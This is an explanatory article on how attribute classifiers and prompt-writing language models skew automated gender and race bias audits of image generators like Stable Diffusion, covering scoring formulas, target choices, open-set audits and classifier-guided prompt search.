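# How attribute classifiers and prompt-writing language models distort bias audits of image generators

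## How an automated bias audit works

A bias audit of a text-to-image model measures whom the model depicts when the prompt doesn't specify attributes such as gender or race. Auditors repeatedly request "a photo of a scientist", then count how many of the people in the pictures look like men or women, or look White, Black or Asian. Other models now do most of the counting, and language models write some of the prompts. These helper models have biases of their own. In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026) describe a search for prompts that produce strongly skewed images. They acknowledge that the classifiers and the language model they use both affect which prompts the search finds, "imparting their own biased representations". The final percentages in an audit don't distinguish skew caused by the helper models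 from skew in the model under audit.

A bias audit tests an image generator, a model that makes images from a text prompt. Many image generators, including the widely studied Stable Diffusion family, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps guided by the text. Different starting noise produces a different image, so an auditor learns almost nothing from one image and instead measures the mix of people across many. The auditor uses probe prompts, which leave gender or race unstated so that the generator has to supply it.

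An attribute classifier is any model that assigns a gender, race or similar label to a depicted person. Some are networks trained on labelled photographs of faces. Others are general models of images and text, and *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) describes two ways of using them. An auditor can compare the image with sentences such as "a photo of a woman" and take the closest match, or ask the model for the gender of the person shown. In both cases the label describes appearance. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) points out that a generated person has no inner identity that a label could match. "Gender" and "race" therefore refer here to the gender and race that a viewer would assign.

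Auditors turn to automation because they need many images to reduce sampling error. With 100 images of one occupation, the 95% margin around a share of one half is about ten percentage points either way, and reducing it to three takes roughly 1,000 images. An audit needs that many for each prompt on each generator. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) used 56,000 faces from eight generators. At five seconds a face, one annotator would need about 78 hours to label them, and checking whether annotators agree would at least double that. Few auditors label images by hand. *Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 28 published procedures that begin by assigning a gender to the people in the images, and 26 of them use a model to do it.

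### One prompt from start to finish

*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) reports a simple audit of four versions of Stable Diffusion, comparing them on 20 occupations, including "scientist".

An audit starts with a set of prompts. Gupta and Brown put each occupation into five fixed templates, including "a photo of a {occupation}" and "a headshot of a {occupation}". Templates like these are still the usual choice, but Wu and colleagues noted in 2024 that auditors were turning to language models for more varied and natural wording. Plitsis and colleagues instructed a language model to write a one-sentence prompt for a photo of a person without mentioning gender or using gendered pronouns. Such instructions sometimes fail, so they also used a language model to help remove attribute-revealing prompts, which are meant to be neutral but reveal the attribute through a pronoun or a gendered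 name.

Gupta and Brown then generated 20 images for each of the five wordings, using the same 20 random seeds for every generator. This gave 100 images of scientists per generator and 8,000 images in the whole audit.

Some images may be unusable because they show no person, or no visible face. Wei and colleagues discarded every image in which a face detector found no face, and generated replacements until each generator had 1,000 usable faces for each type of prompt. Gupta and Brown kept every image and used the face-analysis package DeepFace to label each one "Man" or "Woman". When an image shows several people, the auditor also needs a rule for which faces to count. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, count only the largest face.

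The audit then converts the labels to percentages. Depending on the generator, DeepFace labelled between 82% and 99% of the scientists as men. The last step compares these percentages with a target distribution, the group shares that the audit treats as unbiased. Gupta and Brown used two targets: equal shares and US labour statistics, in which women hold 48% of science jobs. The share of men was 32 to 49 percentage points above the equal-shares target, and the share of women was 30 to 47 points below the labour-statistics target. The two targets are nearly the same for scientists, which is unusual.

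### The scores

The simplest score is the group share, which is the number of images labelled as group *a* divided by the number of labelled images. It is easy to read, but it can hide opposite skews that cancel in the total. Plitsis and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a set of occupational prompts that Shen and colleagues had written, and the share of men was 0.53. Plitsis and colleagues explain that the share is close to even because the generator depicts mostly men for some occupations and mostly women for others.

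A score computed prompt by prompt avoids the cancellation. For two groups, Shen and colleagues take the absolute difference between the shares within each prompt and then average over the *n* prompts:

D = (1/n) Σ_s | share of men(s) − share of women(s) |

The same generator, given the same test prompts, scores 0.67 on this measure. A score of 0 would mean that every prompt gave an even split of men and women, and 1 that every prompt gave only men or only women. At 0.67, about 84% of the people generated for the average prompt belong to whichever gender dominates it. The near-even 0.53 and the lopsided 0.67 are both correct, but they measure different things, and anyone worried about stereotyped occupations needs the second.

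Two properties of the mean absolute difference affect how to interpret published scores. First, chance alone pushes it above zero, because a random surplus of men in one prompt and a random surplus of women in another add up instead of cancelling out. A generator with no gender bias would score about 0.10 on average with 60 images per prompt, the number Shen and colleagues used for gender, and about 0.25 with ten. Second, its maximum depends on the number of groups. With more than two groups, Shen and colleagues average the difference over all pairs of groups. A generator that only ever depicts one of four races then scores 0.5, the maximum, because half the pairs compare two races that never appear. Their race score for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 0.42, which is much closer to this maximum than their gender score of 0.67 is to its maximum of 1.

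Total variation distance works with any number of groups and any target. If P(i) is the measured share of group *i* and T(i) its target share, then

TVD = ½ Σ_i | P(i) − T(i) |

The distance is the fraction of images that would have to change group for the result to match the target. Wei and colleagues report that the generator SANA drew women in 95.1% of neutral portraits. The target was 49.7%, women's share of the world's population, so the distance is 0.45. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew women in 17.2%, a distance of 0.33. The distance does not show that SANA drew too many women and Stable Diffusion 3.5 too few.

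These scores use different scales. A prompt that yields 84% men has a mean absolute difference of 0.68 and a total variation distance from equal shares of 0.34. On Gupta and Brown's "stereotype score", which is the distance of the male percentage from 50, it gets 34. Luna and colleagues observe that the field has no standard definition of gender bias in image generation, so readers need to know a score's formula and target to interpret it.

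### What goes into a measured share

Gupta and Brown also tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, and in their audit 77% of its images showed men. Plitsis and colleagues got 53% from the same generator. The two audits used different occupations, wording and classifiers, and somewhat different generation settings, so a reader can't determine from the percentages alone which of these accounts for the 24-point gap.

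An identity from elementary probability separates the contributions. Write *s* for a prompt, q(s) for the fraction of the labelled images that come from that prompt, and "true *b*" for an image that human annotators would place in group *b*. Then

measured share of a = Σ_s q(s) Σ_b P(label a | true b, s) · P(true b | s)

For each prompt, the identity starts with the fraction of people in each true group *b* who receive the label *a*, a label that is correct only if *b* and *a* are the same group. It weights each fraction by how common the group is in that prompt's images, adds up the results, and averages these sums over the prompts. The identity holds however accurate the classifier is, because it only sorts the images by prompt and true group and counts them.

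Each of the three factors has a different origin.

- q(s) comes from the prompt writer, whether a person or a language model, who decides which prompts the audit contains and how often each one counts.
- P(label a | true b, s) comes from the attribute classifier. It includes correct labels as well as mistakes, and the *s* inside it allows for prompt-dependent error, a rate of mistakes that differs from one prompt to another.
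- P(true b | s) comes from the image generator. It is the only factor that the audit sets out to measure.

When auditors discard unusable images, all the probabilities refer only to the images they keep. Unless they replace the discarded images, q(s) also shifts towards prompts that rarely produce unusable ones.

If the classifier were perfect, the middle factor would equal 1 for correct labels and 0 for all others, and the measured share would equal the true share for that set of prompts. The share of men varies with the prompt, so the overall figure depends on how the audit weights the prompts. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated images of people, comes with two images from the generator Midjourney for each of 67 occupations, one prompted with the occupation's name and the other with a description of the role. No prompt stated a gender. Men appeared in 82.1% of the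 images when the prompt named the occupation and in 65.7% when it described the role. The reported overall figure, 73.9%, is the average of the two because the set contains equally many prompts of each style. An audit that only named occupations would have reported 82.1%. With one image per prompt, the gap amounts to eleven images, so its exact size is uncertain, but the dependence on q(s) holds regardless.

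### The choice of target

An auditor needs a target to judge whether a group's measured share of the images is biased, and the common targets differ sharply. In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) distinguish demographic parity, which requires equal shares regardless of real-world demographics, from proportional representation, which requires shares that match real statistics such as workforce or census figures.

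The audit by Gupta and Brown shows that the choice of target can change which result looks worse. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, 98% of pilots were men. That is 48 points from equal shares, out of a possible 50, but women make up only 9% of pilots in the US workforce, so measured against that target the shortfall of women is seven points. In an earlier version, Stable Diffusion XL, 69% of hair stylists were men. That is a moderate 19 points from equal shares, but women make up 92% of the real occupation, so the shortfall is 61 points.

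For race, the choice of comparison population also matters. Wei and colleagues compared their generators with the world population, which they count as about 11% White, and found White people heavily overrepresented in most of them. The excess shrank when they compared the Western generators with US and European populations. Their conclusions about gender and age held under both comparisons. The choice of target can therefore change an audit's findings for one attribute but not another, and reporting results for both targets takes little extra work.

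Each of these targets depends on the auditors' choices. No global statistics on race exist, so Wei and colleagues assigned most countries' populations to a single racial group and added them up, using census figures for mixed populations such as that of the United States. Gupta and Brown set their target for "cleaner" at 46% women by averaging the figures for janitors, about 29% women, and for maids and housekeepers, about 89%. Even a target of equal shares depends on how auditors define the categories. Shen and colleagues merge White, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one of four classes, so their uniform target gives the three groups together a quarter of the images.

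Better measurement cannot settle which target is right. Shen and colleagues let the user set the target because, they write, absolute equality "might not always be the ideal outcome". Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, compare images with US census data but call the meaning of "unbiased" a normative question and decline to answer it. Smith and colleagues use "bias" for the measured disparity and "fairness" for the goal, and they object that automated audits often adopt equal shares "without a well-justified target". They add that most audits set no threshold for how close to the target is close enough, so these audits can measure a generator's distance from the target but not determine whether that distance is acceptable.

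The choice of benchmark is a value judgement, separate from the classifier's measurement error, but both affect the final score. Suppose human annotators would count 70% of the people in a set of images as men, and the classifier reports 73%. If the benchmark is equal shares of men and women, the error makes the generator look worse by raising the gap from 20 points to 23. If the benchmark is a workforce that is 75% male, the same error makes the generator look better by reducing the gap from 5 points to 2.

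## How the language model that writes the prompts shifts the result

Two auditors can test the same image generator with the same classifier and report different percentages because they used different prompts. When a language model writes the prompts, its tendencies determine which occupations and scenes the audit contains and how the prompts describe them. In some audits, a language model also lists the attributes to measure.

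### The mix of occupations

Suppose a generator depicts 90% of engineers and 10% of nurses as men. An audit with the same number of prompts for each occupation finds 50% men. If three quarters of the prompts are about engineers, the figure becomes 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 10 = 70%, and other weights give anything between 10% and 90%. The mean absolute difference is 0.8 for every mix, because the shares of men and women differ by 80 points in both occupations.

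That steadiness is partly due to the occupations chosen for the example. If a third of the prompts are about pharmacists, whom the generator depicts as men and women equally often, and the rest are split between engineers and nurses, the mean absolute difference falls to 0.53. So this score, too, depends on how many strongly skewed occupations the prompt writer includes. The mix has no effect if the generator treats all prompts alike. For example, if a generator depicted 80% of people as men whatever their job, an audit would find 80% men with any mix.

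Plitsis and colleagues ran two prompt sets through the same generators and used the same classifiers for both. The set they call human-curated consisted of Shen and colleagues' test prompts, all of the form "A photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person". Mistral-7B, a small open-weight language model, wrote the other set and was told not to mention gender (or, in the race audit, race or ethnicity). Its 100 prompts all began "A photo of a person working as a", and each was used to generate ten images. The table shows the measured shares with their 95% margins.

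| Generator | Group | Human-curated prompts | Mistral-7B prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Men | 0.53 ± 0.02 | 0.69 ± 0.06 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Men | 0.66 ± 0.03 | 0.68 ± 0.07 |
| SDXL | Men | 0.61 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.06 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | White | 0.77 ± 0.02 | 0.76 ± 0.05 |
| 1.5, fine-tuned to reduce bias | Men | 0.49 ± 0.02 | 0.59 ± 0.06 |
| 1.5, fine-tuned to reduce bias | White | 0.28 ± 0.01 | 0.48 ± 0.04 |
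| 1.5 with DiffLens | Men | 0.31 ± 0.01 | 0.44 ± 0.05 |

"White" is a merged class defined by Shen and colleagues. It is one of four classes, so parity is about 0.25. DiffLens is a debiasing method that adjusts the generator's internal activity while it runs.

With the curated prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 looks close to even because the curators chose occupations with opposite skews. With Mistral's prompts it is 19 points from even, a gap that Plitsis and colleagues think is "likely due to the LLM being biased itself". In their explanation, Mistral wrote mostly about professions that people associate with white men, and the generator reproduced the association.

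This is plausible, but the two sets differ in more than their occupations. The curated template asks for a face, while the other asks for a person at work and lets the language model add clothes, tools or a room. Such details can also affect the gender of the person shown, and a smaller face in a busier scene might change how often the classifier errs. Plitsis and colleagues don't report how many of Mistral's occupations are stereotypically male, which would be the direct check. Pronouns and gendered names are an unlikely cause, since the researchers removed the prompts they found to be attribute-revealing, at most 1% of Mistral's.

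Part of their data suggests that the occupations are the cause. When they fixed the occupation and had Mistral complete the sentence, 69% of scientists and 62% of artists were men, compared with 65% and 58% for the same occupations without modifiers. If those figures are comparable, Mistral's descriptions added about four points, far less than the 16-point gap between the prompt sets. However, this comparison covers only two occupations.

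The result for Stable Diffusion 2.1 suggests that Mistral did not simply pick male-dominated jobs. Mistral's prompts raised the male share by 12 points on SDXL but by only two on 2.1. Male-dominated jobs should have raised it on both, unless 2.1 has weaker stereotypes about those jobs. However, the true difference on 2.1 could be anywhere from about −6 to +10 points, so a smaller effect remains possible.

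The near-identical White shares on Stable Diffusion 1.5 are weak evidence about whether Mistral favoured occupations associated with white people. Favouring them should raise the share, but not by much if the generator depicts mostly White people in nearly every occupation. A cleaner experiment would swap the occupations between Mistral's template and the curated one, which would show whether the male share depends on the choice of occupations or the wording.

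The 20-point gap in White share on the fine-tuned model probably has a different cause. Shen and colleagues trained that model on prompts like the curated ones, so the curated test measures how well the training worked on familiar wording. Fine-tuning cut the White share by 49 points on the curated prompts but by only 28 on Mistral's, so the debiasing carried over only partly to new prompts. The gap could therefore appear even if Mistral had no racial bias. The partial carryover is a real property of the generator, and an audit using only the curated prompts would have missed it.

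The choice of prompts can also change which debiasing method looks better. Fine-tuning looks clearly better on the curated prompts, where the fine-tuned model is one point from an even gender split and DiffLens is 19 points away, with too few men. On Mistral's prompts, the fine-tuned model is nine points away and DiffLens is six, a difference within the margins of error. The two methods were probably not given identical prompts, because Plitsis and colleagues report different perplexities for the two sets, and perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, depends on the text alone.

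Mistral's prompts also give less precise results than the number of images suggests. A thousand independent images would give a margin of about three points around a share of 0.69, but the reported margin is six, probably because the male share varies greatly from prompt to prompt. If so, ten images of one occupation carry much less information than ten images of different occupations. Adding prompts would then narrow the margin much more than adding images per prompt, as long as the language model doesn't keep writing about the same few jobs.

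The male shares of 0.53 and 0.69 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 each hold only for their own set of prompts, so neither is the model's true male share. An auditor could get other figures by weighting occupations by how many people work in them or how often users request them. Reweighting is simple once someone has decided which mix of occupations the audit should represent. When a language model writes the prompts, its output determines the mix by default, and the auditor may not notice that there was a choice to make.

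### Near-synonyms and added detail

Wording can change the result even when the prompts mention no occupation. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, gave an early Stable Diffusion model prompts that began "A photo with the face of" and ended with one of four neutral phrases. Crowd workers then labelled the gender of the people in about 2,000 images. The female shares were:

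- "an individual": 0.186
- "one person": 0.226
- "a human being": 0.262
- "a person": 0.548

Sampling error can't explain the 32-point gap between "one person" and "a person", because the margin of error for each phrase is around four points if the images were divided about equally between the phrases. Classifier error can't explain it either, because people labeled the images. An audit with a target of equal shares would report a large surplus of men if it used "one person" and a slight surplus of women if it used "a person". Teo and colleagues also generated images for two phrases from the same random seeds, and in some pairs the gender changed while the pose and other general features stayed the same.

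The wording of the prompt also affected smiling. Most of the people in these images were not smiling, but smiles were more common when the prompt contained the word "person". Gender didn't follow this pattern, since "one person" and "a person" gave very different results. An auditor therefore can't assume that a phrase that is neutral for one attribute is neutral for others.

If a language model opens every prompt with the same stock phrase, that phrase's offset may therefore affect the results of all of them, and adding occupations won't remove it. If an audit varies its wording widely, the offsets of different phrases partly average out. The four phrases above average 31% women, which is less arbitrary than either extreme.

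*Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) describes an attempt to trace such effects to single words by replacing one word of the prompt at a time. A masked language model, which is trained to fill in missing words, supplies the replacements, and the generator makes one image for each altered prompt. A word has a large influence on a group if replacing it changes how often that group appears. The comparison depends on which replacements the masked model supplies, so a language model affects this measurement too.

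In *GradBias*, D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues (2024) use a method that needs less computation because it doesn't generate new images for every replacement. They give a visual question-answering model a generated image and a question about, for example, the person's gender. They then trace gradients from the model's answer back to the generator's prompt to compute how sensitive the answer is to each word. They report that neutral words can influence the outcome significantly, and suggest that the gender-neutral word "kitchen" might do so. They treat the replacement method as the upper bound and take their ground truth from it, so agreement between the two methods isn't independent confirmation.

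Adding description to a prompt can change the results as much as the near-synonyms do. In Plitsis and colleagues' tests of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the prompt "artist" gave 58% men. Adding "focusing intently" raised that to 79%, while adding "ethereally beautiful" gave 84% women. These are extreme cases, because the phrases came from a search for skewed prompts guided by an attribute classifier. But a language model asked for vivid or natural prompts will add similar details, which can skew the results even if nobody intends a bias.

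These tests all used older versions of Stable Diffusion. For two newer generators, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the closest evidence comes from another experiment by Plitsis and colleagues, who told Mistral to write prompts that subtly favour men or women "while still appearing gender-neutral". Compared with ordinary prompts, those meant to favour men raised the male share from 0.55 to 0.81 on Flux and from 0.51 to 0.79 on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Those meant to favour women raised the female share from 0.42 to 0.68 on Flux and from 0.31 to 0.47 on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The prompts could differ in occupation as well as wording, so this experiment measures the two effects together. It shows that newer generators still respond strongly to cues in prompts that never mention gender, but not whether "one person" and "a person" still give different results.

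In the ordinary Stable Diffusion 3.5 results, the male share is 0.51 and the female share is 0.31. Presumably the classifier gave the remaining 18% of images no gender, for instance because they showed no usable face. About 62% of the labelled images showed men, so the male share of 0.51 does not mean parity. The model that writes the prompts can also affect how many images get a gender label. When Mistral wrote prompts about a person with an object instead of a job, the male and female shares for Stable Diffusion 1.5 added up to just 0.10.

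### Deciding what to measure

In the audits so far, people chose the attributes and language models only wrote prompts about them. Open-set audits hand over the first task as well. D’Incà and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *OpenBias* (2024), and they set out its steps again in *GradBias*:

1. A language model receives a real image caption, with instructions and examples, and returns a list of possible biases. Each entry has a name, a set of classes and a question. For "A chef cooking", one entry might be "person gender", with the classes "man" and "woman" and the question "What is the gender of the chef?"
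2. The pipeline pools the entries from all captions. The class list for each bias is the union of the classes that the language model named for it in any caption.
3. Two filters remove captions that already contain the answer. A caption about a large dog, for example, can't serve to test for bias in dog size. The language model makes a first pass, and a search for the class names and their synonyms makes a second.
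4. The generator under audit makes several images for each remaining caption.
5. A visual question-answering model answers the question for each image, and it may answer only from the class list.
6. The pipeline converts the answers into a score between 0 and 1.

The score uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers spread over the classes. If p(c) is the share of answers in class *c* and |C| is the number of classes, then

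B = 1 + Σ_c p(c) log p(c) / log |C|

An even spread over all classes gives 0, and a single class for every image gives 1.

The language model's class list therefore affects the score directly. If the only classes are "man" and "woman", and the answers are 70% "man" and 30% "woman", B is 0.12. If the language model also listed "non-binary" for a caption, and the question-answering model never gave that answer, B for the same images would be 0.44. Even an exact 50:50 split of men and women would then score 0.37. An auditor may well think that a generator ought to depict non-binary people, but should then adopt that target openly rather than let it depend on what a language model happened to list.

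*OpenBias* can apply the score to single captions or to shares averaged over all captions. The averaged score depends on the mix of prompts, as in the example of engineers and nurses. With 90% men in one occupation and 10% in the other, each scores 0.53 alone. Together they score 0 when averaged equally and 0.12 in the 75:25 mix.

The pipeline can measure only the biases that the language model lists. If no entry mentions religion, the question-answering model gets no question about it. Religion then doesn't appear in the results, and a reader can't tell whether the audit found no religious bias or didn't test for it.

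*TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, 2023) relies on the language model even more, starting from a single prompt that the user supplies. GPT-3.5 first lists the "axes" of bias that the prompt might lead to. It then writes counterfactual prompts for each axis, which are copies of the original with one concept changed, such as "a female philosopher" for "a philosopher". A last query puts the output into a machine-readable format. The generator makes 48 images for each prompt, including the original, and a vision-language model answers questions about all of them.

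*TIBET* then compares word counts in the answers. It treats the original images as closer to a counterfactual's images when the answers for the two sets share more words. The bias score for an axis is low if the original images are about equally close to every counterfactual on that axis, and high if they are much closer to one than to the others. For "a philosopher" on Stable Diffusion 2.1, culture, gender and facial expression scored highest, and the answers often described the philosophers as Greek. A standard audit of occupations by gender and race could have found the gender bias, but not the biases in culture or facial expression.

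Plitsis and colleagues describe a third system of this type, GELDA. Given a user's prompt, a language model proposes modifiers that might carry bias, and a visual question-answering model evaluates them.

Chinchure and colleagues used 100 prompts to test how much such lists miss. For each prompt, five crowd workers judged ten possible axes, some from GPT-3.5's list and the rest drawn at random from other biases. The workers agreed with 90% of the axes on GPT-3.5's list. GPT-3.5 had named 54% of all the axes that the workers considered relevant, and 87% of those for common societal biases such as gender and age.

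These recall figures are probably too high. The workers could only accept or reject the axes they were shown, so an axis that appeared neither on GPT-3.5's list nor in the random draw could not count as missing. They also judged the prompts without seeing any images. The test therefore compares a language model's predictions with people's expectations, and a generator's actual biases might differ from both.

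In the published list of prompts and axes, GPT-3.5 named location, perception of danger, stereotypes and socioeconomic status for "person standing in an empty dark street", but neither gender nor race. An auditor would surely want to check both in a scene that suggests crime. GPT-3.5 also named neither for "sailor on a sinking ship". It named race for "a photo of a tailor in Africa" but not for the otherwise identical prompt about a tailor in China. Such differences would distort an average of race scores taken over the prompts for which the language model named race, because the average would leave out prompts that the model did not associate with race, such as the one about the tailor in China.

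The counterfactual prompts can also change more than one concept at once. Chinchure and colleagues print several language models' responses to the prompt "Two Indian Astronauts having Indian Buffet on Mars". ChatGPT had instructions to change one concept at a time, but its counterfactuals include two scientists eating Chinese hot pot, which changes both the profession and the food. Its male and female versions both leave out that the astronauts are Indian. Differences between the resulting sets of images could come from any of these changes.

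Google's Bard wrongly stated that the prompt specified two male astronauts, though the prompt gives no gender, and then offered female astronauts as the alternative. ChatGPT correctly noted that the gender was open. Bard's error shows how a language model can introduce a stereotype into an audit when it interprets a prompt, even before it writes one. This is a single response from a 2023 model that has long been out of use, so it doesn't show how often current models make the same error.

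### Coverage and its alternatives

The case for open-set methods is that fixed lists have worse gaps. An audit of 20 occupations by gender can't find a bias in leisure scenes, or in attributes nobody thought to include. D'Incà and colleagues give the caption "A person using a laptop in the kitchen", for which a fixed list would check gender, age and race but miss the brand of the laptop and the style of the kitchen. Those two may not matter, but religion, disability and dress are harder to dismiss, and they are rarely on fixed lists. Even an unreliable list of suggestions can help an auditor who adds it to the core attributes instead of replacing them. *TIBET*'s omission of gender and race for the dark street would then do no harm, because the auditor would test for both anyway.

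Another option is to look for biases in the images first. *AutoDebias* (2025) uses a vision-language model to examine generated images without a fixed set of categories. On the paper's own benchmark, it identified biases with 91.6% accuracy when given ten examples, against 31.1% for *OpenBias*, which produced no result for details such as "spiky hair" or "sleeve tattoo". The comparison favours *AutoDebias* because human annotators had selected images that contained only the target biases and removed ambiguous cases, while *OpenBias* was built to assess whole collections of images. Still, a method that starts from images can find biases that a language model wouldn't predict from the caption, though its results depend on what the vision-language model detects.

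People can also write or select the prompts. According to Plitsis and colleagues, Girrbach and colleagues responded to the field's focus on occupations with a human-annotated set of prompts that also covers objects, activities and contexts. Such a set widens the range of scenes without relying on a language model to choose which ones to test. Habit also shapes the prompts people choose, as the curated occupations showed. But auditors can inspect a fixed set and all use the same one, whereas a language model may produce different prompts each time.

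*MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) searches for prompts that produce unusually uniform images. Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model from Meta, writes 15 starting prompts of up to eight words. The generator makes 15 images for each prompt, and the method keeps the five prompts with the strongest bias. Llama then writes two variations of each, such as changing "a doctor" to "a nurse" or "a dentist", and adds five new random prompts for the next round. After several rounds, the auditor gets the most biased prompts found.

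The method scores bias without naming attributes or classes. For each prompt, the language model writes 15 more specific variations that cover different ways to picture it. CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, then compares every variation with every image. If no image matches "a male nurse" well, the generator has missed that variation. The score combines the number of missed variations with the number of images that match none of the variations.

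Cohen and colleagues compare *MineTheGap* with *OpenBias* on the prompt "The person is holding a hotdog with onions on it". *OpenBias* generated questions about the person's gender, age and activity, which did not apply because the images showed no identifiable person. It also generated a question about the type of food, which the prompt already specified. The variations in *MineTheGap* included different places and a child holding the hot dog, and the images covered neither.

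People mostly agree with the search's results. In 40 comparisons, participants saw the images for a mined prompt next to those for a random prompt and chose the less biased set. A majority chose the mined prompt's images in only four comparisons. The score's ranking of occupations by gender bias also correlates at 0.72 with US labour statistics, against 0.64 for *OpenBias*. But for that test Cohen and colleagues built the variations by systematically combining genders and races, instead of having the language model write them. The correlation therefore supports the way the score compares texts and images, but doesn't show that the language model can think of the right variations.

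That ability matters because the variations serve as the target distribution. If the language model writes 15 versions of "a scientist" and none uses a wheelchair, the generator isn't penalized for never depicting one who does. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the language model "itself might be biased". They tried two other language models and found that all three led to fairly similar prompts, which differed from the human-written captions in COCO, a widely used set of captioned photographs. Part of the similarity must come from the search, which selected for the same property each time. The similarity may also mean that language models share patterns that human writing lacks. If so, replacing one language model with another is a weak test of whether the prompt writer has distorted an audit.

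An auditor who mines prompts on one generator and then uses them to rank several puts that generator at a disadvantage. Cohen and colleagues ran the prompts mined for each of four generators through the other three, and every generator scored worst on the prompts mined for it.

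## Prompt search guided by an attribute classifier

*MineTheGap* has a language model write whole prompts and scores them afterwards. Bias-Guided Prompt Search, which Plitsis and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, steers the language model as it writes. After each token (a word or part of a word), an attribute classifier guides the text towards prompts that produce mostly images of the group the auditor has chosen, such as men or Black people. The unguided Mistral prompts in the previous section were the baseline for this search.

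An audit of this kind uses attribute classifiers first to choose the prompts and then to label the images. Errors at the first stage matter more than they would in an ordinary audit. The search selects prompts with high scores, and a prompt can score high either because it yields many men or because the classifier mistakes women for men.

### How the search works

The search gives every candidate prompt *s* a score for the target group *a*:

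J(a, s) = log P(s) + λ log [ (1/K) Σ_k P(a | s, noise k) ]

P(s) is the probability that the language model writes *s* when instructed not to mention the attribute. For the second term, the generator starts K images of the prompt from different random noise, and the steering classifier estimates the probability that each will show group *a*. Averaging the K estimates reduces the effect of any one image that scores high by chance. The weight λ sets how much the classifier counts relative to the language model.

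With λ = 1, the score is the log of the probability that the language model writes the prompt and an image made from it shows the target group. The main experiments use λ = 10 and λ = 100. At λ = 100, the search maximises the probability that the language model writes the prompt and a hundred independent images made from it all show the group. If a change of wording raises the classifier's average from 0.5 to 0.9, then at λ = 10 it improves the score even if it makes the prompt 350 times less probable. For a 20-token prompt, that is a loss of about a quarter of the probability per token. At λ = 100, the same change improves the score even if each of the 20 tokens becomes 19 times less probable.

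Scoring every possible sentence is impossible, so the method uses beam search, which extends several partial sentences in parallel and drops the weakest at each step. With the settings that Plitsis and colleagues list for Stable Diffusion 1.5, it works as follows:

1. The language model receives the instruction and the opening "A photo of a person working as a". The search draws the next token at random from the model's predictions, so that repeated runs produce different prompts.
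2. The language model proposes continuations for each of ten partial prompts, and the search samples 100 candidates from them.
3. The generator starts ten images for each candidate and stops halfway, after 25 of 50 denoising steps. The steering classifier reads the generator's internal activations at that point.
4. The search computes J for each candidate and keeps the ten best.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the sentences end or reach 20 tokens. The finished prompt with the highest score is the result.

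Finding one prompt can therefore take up to 20,000 half-finished images. Each experiment collected 100 prompts and generated ten complete images per prompt to measure the group shares.

### What the outside models contribute

The language model determines which prompts count as natural. A phrase that many users type but Mistral rarely generates gets a low P(s), so the search will probably miss it. The opening phrase narrows the range of prompts further, because it turns nearly every prompt into a description of someone at work.

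The steering classifier determines what counts as male or Black. This linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations in the generator's middle layer and turns the sum into probabilities. Plitsis and colleagues took the classifiers for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the developers of DiffLens. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data as about 1,000 images per class, which Stable Diffusion itself generated from prompts such as "a male old Indian person". The word in the prompt served as the label.

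This classifier learns what "male" means from the images Stable Diffusion draws when a prompt contains the word. If the generator gives nearly all of these men short hair, the classifier may learn to treat short hair as male and label some short-haired women as men. The training prompts combine gender with age and race, which makes the classifier less likely to confuse, for example, old with male. *Balancing Act* (2024), an earlier method of the same type, trained its classifier on labels from another attribute classifier, so it could inherit that classifier's mistakes.

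Separate classifiers label the finished images, using the face in each image instead of the generator's activations. Shen and colleagues trained the gender classifier on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with binary gender labels, and the race classifier on FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by race, gender and age. The steering classifier for race has a class called White, while the evaluation classifier puts White, Middle Eastern and Latino people in one class. A prompt that replaces Latino people with White people can therefore raise the search score without changing the measured share.

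### What the search found

The table shows the target group's share under four ways of writing prompts with Mistral. The "biased instruction" is the previous section's request for subtly skewed prompts, which uses no classifier. Margins of error range from three to seven points, and a few images received no gender label.

| Target and prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.5, fine-tuned to reduce bias | 1.5 with DiffLens |
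|---|---|---|---|
| Men: neutral instruction | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Men: biased instruction | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Men: search, λ = 10 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Men: search, λ = 100 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Women: neutral instruction | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Women: biased instruction | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Women: search, λ = 10 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Women: search, λ = 100 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.71 |

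The strong search raised the male share on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.69 to 0.91 and the female share from 0.27 to 0.66. The biased instruction alone accounts for 16 of the 22 points for men, and it requires no access to the generator's activations and almost no compute. On the fine-tuned model, the search barely improved on the instruction for either gender. It was clearly better than the instruction at finding prompts that yield women on the original model and men under DiffLens.

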